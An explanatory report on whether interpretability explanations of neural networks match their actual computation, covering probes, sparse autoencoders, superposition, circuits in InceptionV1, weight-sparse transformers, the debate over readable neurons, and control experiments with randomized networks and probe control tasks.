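# When explanations of neural networks do not match the computation, and how researchers test them

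## What it means for an explanation to match the computation

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its internal numbers (billions of them, in a large language model), and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers study these numbers and describe what parts of the network do, for example, that one unit detects curves or that a group of units picks out a name from earlier in the sentence. Such a description can be clear and well illustrated but still false, because the network may produce the same behaviour in some other way. The problem is most serious in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain step by step how a network gets from input to output.

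### Layers, neurons and weights

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, each output number comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by its own weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In symbols, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, where ReLU is the last step, which replaces a negative total with zero.

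A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers that its neurons take on, change with every input. The weights hold the procedure, and the activations are a record of one run of it. A researcher with access to the network can read both exactly, but neither is labeled with what it represents.

Language models are mostly transformers, an architecture with a little more structure. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. Blocks called MLPs, built from neurons like the one above, work on each token separately. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the state after layer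 $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

(This leaves out a rescaling step.) The sum is what allows a researcher to ask what one component contributed.

### Features and superposition

Some neurons respond to roughly one thing, while others respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, gives examples of both from an image classifier called InceptionV1. It describes neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, neurons that respond to dog heads, and one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images generated to activate that last neuron as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with no shape common to all of them. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.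 Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them applies to 25 pairs of meanings.

Researchers usually describe a network's computation in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues proposed that networks store features as directions, where a direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds the results. A single neuron is the special case where every weight but one is zero. This hypothesis has exceptions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which a single direction cannot represent.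 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also point out that "feature" sometimes means the property (the Golden Gate Bridge, say) and sometimes the thing inside the network that encodes it. This report uses "feature" for the property and "direction" for the way the network stores it.

The leading explanation for why a network would mix several features in one neuron is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. In InceptionV1, for example, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by looking for wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two rarely appear in the same photograph.

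A network can store three features in only two numbers by giving them unit directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, and ReLU turns them into $1, 0, 0$, which recovers the features perfectly. If the first two are present together, each at strength 1, the readings are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$, and both features come out at half strength. The scheme works as long as features are rare enough not to occur together. It also works much better in larger spaces, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles.

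Superposition is well supported in toy networks like this one, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They note that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Two ways to look for a direction

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, collects inputs with and without it, and records the network's activations on each. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier does well on fresh inputs, the activations carry information about the property. But later layers may not use that information, which may be left over from an earlier step.

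A sparse autoencoder starts from no property at all. It is a second, small network that takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a much longer list $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b)$, in which almost every entry should be zero. It then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{\text{out}} z$. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a direction, and the entries of $z$ give the amount of each direction in the mixture. Training minimises, on average over a great many activations,

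$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, and it pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at once. A count of the non-zero entries would be closer to what researchers want, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Penalizing the sum shrinks entries even when a feature is plainly present. Without a fixed length for the columns, training could also lower the penalty by making the entries small and the columns long, with no gain in sparsity. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that produce the largest values of each entry and writes a label for it.

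Neither term of that loss depends on what the rest of the network does with $h$. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the activations accurately from directions that no later layer uses, and the labels could still look sensible. Barez and colleagues list this as a standard pitfall of the field.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the usual form of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce convincing reasons that need not have any connection with how the classifier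 works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation.

On their account, asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness. People need the explanation because they don't already understand the model, so they can only rate how convincing it is. There is a small exception, since someone who has worked out a tiny network by hand can check a description against it, but the argument holds for any network large enough to be interesting.

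An explanation can also be useful without matching the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights appear with correct answers, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what drove the decision.

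They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough for a person to read leaves something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would prefer to know how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and in which region of inputs. How faithful it needs to be depends on its purpose. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that interpretability might one day support claims such as that a model will never lie. A description that holds only on ordinary inputs is not enough to support such a claim, because the inputs that matter may be unusual ones.

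### Representing and computing

A researcher can describe what a layer represents or how the network computes one thing from another. Describing the computation is riskier, because a description can fit the observed data closely but get the mechanism wrong, and then it may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms put the same list in the same order, so a correct account of the list before and after doesn't identify the algorithm. In his view, a description of what a layer represents has more room for error, because even an awkward choice of directions gives a valid account of what the activations contain.

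In philosophy, Williams and colleagues reserve the word "representation" for an internal state whose function is to carry information and thereby drive behaviour, so a mere correlate would not even count as a representation. They also doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. An organism doesn't have one either, since its cells and organs are both real. That seems right, and it means that two quite different descriptions can both be faithful at different levels of detail, though a description can still be false at every level.

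### The dog-head detector

Networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, which includes around a hundred kinds of dog, reliably contain dog-head detectors. Suppose a researcher guesses that a network has one and uses a probe to look for it in each layer. Olah asks what happens at the layer just before the detector appears, which has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes.

Their strengths are $s$, $f$ and $e$, each between 0 and 1. The numbers here are invented, but the structure of the example is his. A dog's head gives something close to $(1,1,1)$, a fur coat gives $(0,1,0)$, and a cat gives perhaps $(0.2,1,1)$. A probe that computes $s+f+e$ and answers "dog head" when the sum is above 2.5 will be right on nearly every photograph. The researcher will then report a dog-head detector in this layer, even though it was the probe that added the three strengths.

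Whether a direction in a layer deserves attention depends on what the network does with it. Every weighted sum of neurons is a direction, so a layer that contains the direction with equal weight on all three neurons also contains one for snouts plus fur minus eyes, and many others. Even if features are directions, then, the presence of the equal-weight direction isn't enough to show that the layer already has the feature. Olah makes the mild claim that the layer "isn't best understood" as having the feature yet.

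In InceptionV1 the answer is known in some detail. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit, a set of features and the weights between them, in which heads that face left and heads that face right have separate pathways over three layers. Each pathway inhibits the other, and neurons at the end respond to either. They remark that the network could easily have done something cruder and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The cruder method is exactly what the probe uses. So the probe gets the layer wrong and the method wrong as well, and its accuracy gives no hint of either mistake, because in ordinary photographs the eyes and the snout are where they should be. A scrambled dog's face ought to separate the two methods, at least partly. (Some shorter paths also run around the left and right pathways, so the real circuit is not perfectly tidy.)

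The probe is adequate for detecting pictures of dogs, but the mismatch matters when someone uses its description to change the network. Deleting the "dog head" direction from that layer changes the fur coat's activations from $(0,1,0)$ to $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, so the response to fur falls by a third even though the picture has no dog in it.

The researcher's hypothesis was correct, since the network does detect dog heads. The layers before the detector must therefore contain the features it is built from, and a probe can combine those features into a detector of its own. A wrong hypothesis would find nearly as much support. Fur textures and dog bodies appear in the same pictures, so a detector for one will pass many tests for the other, and a large network computes so many things that something in it will correlate with almost any sensible guess. A researcher who starts from a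 guess and looks for agreement will therefore find some, but the same would have happened with rival guesses, so the agreement gives little reason to prefer this one. Olah proposes starting from the small pieces instead, and treating circuits as a foundation to which larger claims should in principle reduce.

### How descriptions drift

The probe's mistake is only one way a description can fail to match the computation, and a single study can have several such problems at once.

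- Correlation passes for use. Activations carry information that no later layer reads, and a probe will find it all the same.
- Someone picks the examples by hand. The inputs that excite a unit most may share an obvious theme while its weaker responses, usually far more numerous, share none.
- The network has redundant pathways. A researcher may find one and take it for the whole mechanism, or may switch it off (ablation) or swap in its activations from another input (activation patching), see no change because a second pathway does the same job, and conclude that it does nothing.
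- The object of study is an approximation. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders (sparse networks that stand in for a layer by predicting its output from its input) are never exact copies, so an analysis can be right about the stand-in and wrong about the original.
- Words replace numbers. "Dog heads" is much shorter than the pattern of activations it summarises, and readers fill the gap with what they know about dogs.

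## Reading the computation from the weights

Olah's remedy for misleading probes was to start with small pieces of a network and work upwards. A researcher finds out what a few neurons respond to, reads the weights between them, and writes down the procedure those weights carry out. The description covers very little of the network, but if it is wrong, other people can show that.

### Circuits as a foundation

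In 2020 interpretability researchers had no agreed way of telling a good result from a bad one. Olah and colleagues describe two proposals: some machine-learning researchers wanted benchmarks, and some researchers who study how people use computers wanted user studies. Both methods tend to favor useful explanations, but Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation was true. They followed the natural sciences, where a claim has to survive attempts to refute it. Such claims are very hard to make about a whole network, so they studied very small parts instead. Someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit one of its weights, using only arithmetic if the circuit is small enough, and then make the edit to check.

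Take a single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each either 0 or 1. The constant $-1$ is the bias.

| $a$ | $b$ | Output with bias $-1$ | Output with bias $0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the original bias, the unit fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes an AND. Anyone who has read the weights can predict that setting the bias to 0 will make the unit fire when either input is on.

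A researcher might instead have trained a probe to detect when both inputs are on. A probe that outputs "yes" when the unit's output is above 0.5 is always right. A probe applied directly to $a$ and $b$ that outputs "yes" when their sum is above 1.5 is also always right, although the network hasn't computed the AND at that point. Neither probe's perfect accuracy shows what the bias does. After the edit, the probe on the unit's output is wrong for two of the four inputs, while the probe on $a$ and $b$ is as accurate as before.

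Researchers who study language models want to understand more than a single AND. Olah and colleagues argued that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, which would make circuits an "epistemic foundation" for the field. Olah later described this foundation as a fallback. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms, and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can go down to that level when they need to check a claim or translate between two ways of describing the same thing. A detailed theory may also predict where a broader one will fail. For instance, the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses, and only a finer-grained theory predicts that exception. Olah expected much of the exciting work to happen at higher levels of abstraction, with circuits used to check it.

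The comparison with programs makes the task look somewhat easier than it is. A compiler translates a program that someone wrote into machine instructions. Nobody wrote a program for a trained network, so researchers have to infer one from the weights, and they may get it wrong. The foundation argument therefore depends on whether people can do this reliably for real circuits.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

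The most thorough early attempt concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier discussed above. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of the arguments consider only a neuron's inputs and outputs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reported the experiments behind those four.

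In feature visualization, a program adjusts the pixels of an image to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, it always produces curves, even when it is also set to produce varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so this is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, not just correlate with their firing. The researchers also drew curves from scratch, and the most effective raised a neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated photographs that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire.

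The remaining argument of this kind uses ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted over 800 image crops by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The crops that excited it most contained curves. But strong responses are rare, so the team also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, and on that measure clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires. When they traced which neurons in the layer below had driven the response, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated crops. They are probably right, but they used the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels meant to test it.

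These experiments establish fairly well what the neurons respond to, but not how the network computes those responses. The dog-head probe shows how wrong an explanation of that computation can be. The other three arguments are about circuits.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one for the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, with positive weights along an arc and small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. Later curve detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that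 anything unrelated to curves also makes these neurons fire.

The neurons in the next layer that take input from the curve detectors respond to things such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they use the curve detectors as one would expect. A probe can't show how later neurons use a feature.

Researchers who understand a network's algorithm should be able to reimplement it. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed drawn curves to these artificial neurons and found that they approximated the neurons learned in training across a range of radii and orientations.

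Rohin Shah, who summarised this work in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that the circuit has around 50,000 parameters and that the author who set the weights did so without looking at the original network. The algorithm is still short. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into better lines and small curves, and finally into full curve detectors. The neurons for different orientations are nearly rotated copies of one another, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

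The hand-built version did not handle changes of colour and texture as the original does, so the description omitted whatever InceptionV1 does to handle them. A written explanation alone would not have revealed this omission, which is a good reason to build a working version. However, reimplementation shows only that an algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, and a different algorithm might have produced it too. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this one comes from its weights, where the researchers had found the algorithm before reimplementing it.

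Olah also reports the kind of edit proposed in the foundation argument. When the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck from the dog-head circuit, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

### What the weights leave open

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected the curve work to take a week, but it took months. They write that the basics of a family of neurons are usually clear at a glance, so most of the time went on details. A safety claim may well depend on those details. In his 2020 slides, Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as well understood, and he wrote that no one understood any non-trivial network. Language models are larger, with billions of parameters. Researchers have proved claims about some very small networks, but reducing a broad statement about a large model to statements about its circuits was a hope in 2020 and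 remained one when Olah restated it in 2023.

Even the curve detectors have many small weights whose role the researchers don't understand. Each one is negligible, but their combined effect might not be. For example, if all the inputs equal 1, a thousand weights of 0.01 contribute as much as ten weights of 1. The large weights are also slightly idealised. Many of these neurons receive their input through a narrow intermediate layer, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one readable grid. They acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU in between.

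A weight also means little by itself. In the first layer of an image network, a weight applies to pixels, so its effect is easy to see. In later layers, it connects two neurons, and a researcher has to understand both to interpret it. That understanding comes largely from activations, so an error in labelling a neuron carries over into the reading of every weight attached to it.

What a unit computes also depends on which inputs it receives. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is an AND only because $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. If $a$ could reach 2, the unit would fire even with $b$ off. If $b$ were on in every input to the network, the unit would copy $a$. The weights are the same in all three cases, so we can only tell them apart by looking at the data.

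Superposition makes this worse. Recall the network that stores three features in two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer reads off the first feature by taking the dot product with its direction, $d_1$. Its effective weight from feature $i$ is then $d_1 \cdot d_i$, which gives

$$1,\quad -\tfrac12,\quad -\tfrac12 .$$

On a literal reading of these weights, the second and third features inhibit the neuron. This inhibition only matters when two features occur together, which is rare in this network. When the second feature occurs alone, the total is $-\tfrac12$, ReLU turns it into 0, and the neuron outputs what it would have with no connection at all. Researchers call these negative weights interference weights, and they are a by-product of representing three features with only two numbers. A large model may have a great many of them, and we can't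 distinguish them from useful weights by looking at the weight matrix alone, because we also need to know which features occur together.

Superposition may also have affected the curve detectors, the best-studied family in the network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues had noticed gaps in the range of orientations that the family covers, and thought that neurons responding to two orientations at once helped to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found in these gaps additional curve detectors that months of work on individual neurons had missed.

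### Two meanings of "circuit"

Olah and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights between them, and they look for circuits to explain what each feature is and how the weights combine them. As researchers turned to language models, many began to use the word less strictly, for a set of components that matter for a task. They find these components by ablating or patching parts of the model and observing the output. The components may be as coarse as whole attention heads, and the researchers may not know what any of them does.

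A circuit in this later sense can show where a computation happens, but the foundation argument doesn't apply to it. Researchers can't use a list of twenty attention heads to predict the effect of changing a particular weight inside one of them, and the list contains no algorithm to reimplement. Readers should therefore check which kind of circuit is meant when researchers claim to have "found the circuit" for some behaviour.

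Some researchers think the definition itself needs work. In the essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (November 2026) criticises their own earlier view that training selects among circuits much as evolution selects among organisms. The author now thinks this view takes the confusing parts for granted, including what exactly a circuit is, and that researchers need a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

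### Training a network to have fewer weights

One response to superposition is to train networks that have less of it. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and kept fewer as training went on, until about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few inputs and outputs, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

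The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. A node here is one neuron, or one channel of an attention head or of the residual stream. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well overall. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance.

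These are circuits in the later sense, found by ablation. Gao and colleagues then read three of them by hand, which took about a day's work each. The simplest has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it controls whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output forward. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts.

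Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens gives only $2/40 = 0.05$, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a short flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

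Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model made both mistakes. The error on long lists appeared in the pruned circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar ability. A probe for nesting depth probably would not have led anyone to try long lists. According to the foundation argument, a description of a mechanism should let researchers predict failures nobody had asked about, and this result is among the best examples.

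The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections. Some further components, which they left out of the description, have another 1,217. They also chose the three circuits because these seemed simple. In harder tasks, individual nodes still contribute to several unrelated functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues don't regard freezing nodes at their average as a perfect test of faithfulness.

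*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also reports that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that is correct for one task may not hold for another.

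The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable. They expect that such networks will probably never match the most capable ones, so the models that can be read this way are not the ones people use. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other quotation mark. A similar attempt on a different task worked less well.

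### Whether neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort rests on a mistake. He was an author of *Zoom In* and did much of the curve detector work. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can mostly study neurons as they are.

Cammarata starts with the car feature in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues offered as a case of superposition. He argues that the network isn't storing a car in the combination of dog neurons that supposedly holds it, because no later neuron reads that combination. He says he knows of no other published circuit of the right shape.

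If he is right, this matters for the foundation argument as well as for superposition, because the paper that proposed circuits as a foundation misread a circuit, and the mistake stood for six years. The paper examined how the network implements the feature but didn't check how the network uses it, although it had carefully made that argument for curves. Its claim was still specific enough for someone to go back to the weights and dispute it.

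Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has the same size and training data but uses architectural improvements that are now common. He then varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range and found that smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that a smaller network packs more unrelated things together.

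His main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies had found nearly the opposite. For example, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

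Much of the change comes from what Cammarata counts as one job. He thinks neurons grow during training, the way a branch puts out smaller branches, and calls this recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. The training history makes the connection clear, but connections are also easy to find after the fact, and someone who expects related jobs will find more of them. Cammarata says the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

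Some independent support came in November 2026 from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier studies had looked at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", so it has a single effect on the output even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single readable neuron is seldom a complete explanation.

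The strongest doubts concern how many neurons there are to read. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested sparsity in one mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of dense models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

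This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could be fully interpretable. But it does make it harder to see how anyone would read the computation. inneratom-ai also found, in two other mixture-of-experts models, that neurons look selective largely because the router has already sorted the tokens by kind. It had not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

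testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more general worry. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results hold for their unpublished architectures, though testingthewaters expects at least some of them to transfer. The choice of prompts matters too, because a major reason for wanting to understand networks is to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. Neurons that look clean on ordinary text may be less so there. As for the 90% figure itself, inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

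## Control experiments on networks with random weights

Researchers can test an explanation method by running all of it, from recording activations to writing labels, on a computational null, which is a comparison network known to lack the claimed mechanism. The usual choice is a network with the same architecture and random weights, which has learned nothing. A result supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. If the method explains the random network equally well, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence that training produced the mechanism described. For example, Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function would mean much less if a judge using the same criteria also arrived at 90% for a network with random weights.

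### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a network's output, usually by highlighting pixels. The simplest kind uses the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much the score $S$ for a class would change if pixel $x$ changed slightly. By 2018 researchers had proposed many refinements and often judged them by how the maps looked.

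Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random ones in 17 steps, working from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. Both procedures destroy what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the network's computation should change.

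Randomizing the network's weights changed gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, stayed the same however much of the network was random. So did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation.

The results for integrated gradients, and for the product of input and gradient, depended on how the team compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, also stayed similar. But when the ranking included the signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The sign, which shows whether a pixel counted for or against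 "junco", had become arbitrary, and a person looking at the map could easily have missed this.

The shape survives because multiplying the gradient by the input sets every background pixel to zero. Suppose four pixels from a handwritten digit have values $(0,0,1,1)$, where 0 is background and 1 is ink. If the gradient is $(3,-2,0.5,-1)$, its product with the input is $(0,0,0.5,-1)$. Any other gradient also gives zeros for the background, so the digit stands out even when the gradient is pure noise.

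Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a single random convolutional filter followed by a ReLU can produce gradient maps that look like outlines. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern stays the same across a uniform patch but changes at an edge. Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that uses no trained model. Someone who sees a bird outlined in such a map may well conclude that the network recognized the bird by its outline.

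In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which they could do only by memorizing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. A method that gives much the same map whether the labels are real or shuffled can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

### Control tasks for probes

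A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may also come from what the probe has learned to compute. The dog-head probe, for example, was accurate because it did the last step of the computation itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do without using the network's knowledge of language.

They started from part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's activations and assigns one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Run" might always count as an adjective, for example, and "the" as a plural noun. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

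$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This probe's slightly higher accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn arbitrary tags almost as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probe complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

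Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words before any context) as its input. The linear probe gave these results:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

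A probe on ELMo's second layer predicts parts of speech just 0.3 points more accurately than a probe on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang still conclude that the second-layer probe relies on something the layer has learned. Its lower score on random tags shows that words are harder to identify from that layer, so it has less opportunity to look up each word's usual tag. Without the random-tag control, the small difference in accuracy would have misleadingly suggested that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

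Control tasks can mislead because a high score on random tags may not come entirely from the probe. The tags depend on the identity of the word, which may be easy to read from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example in which a prompt-based probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

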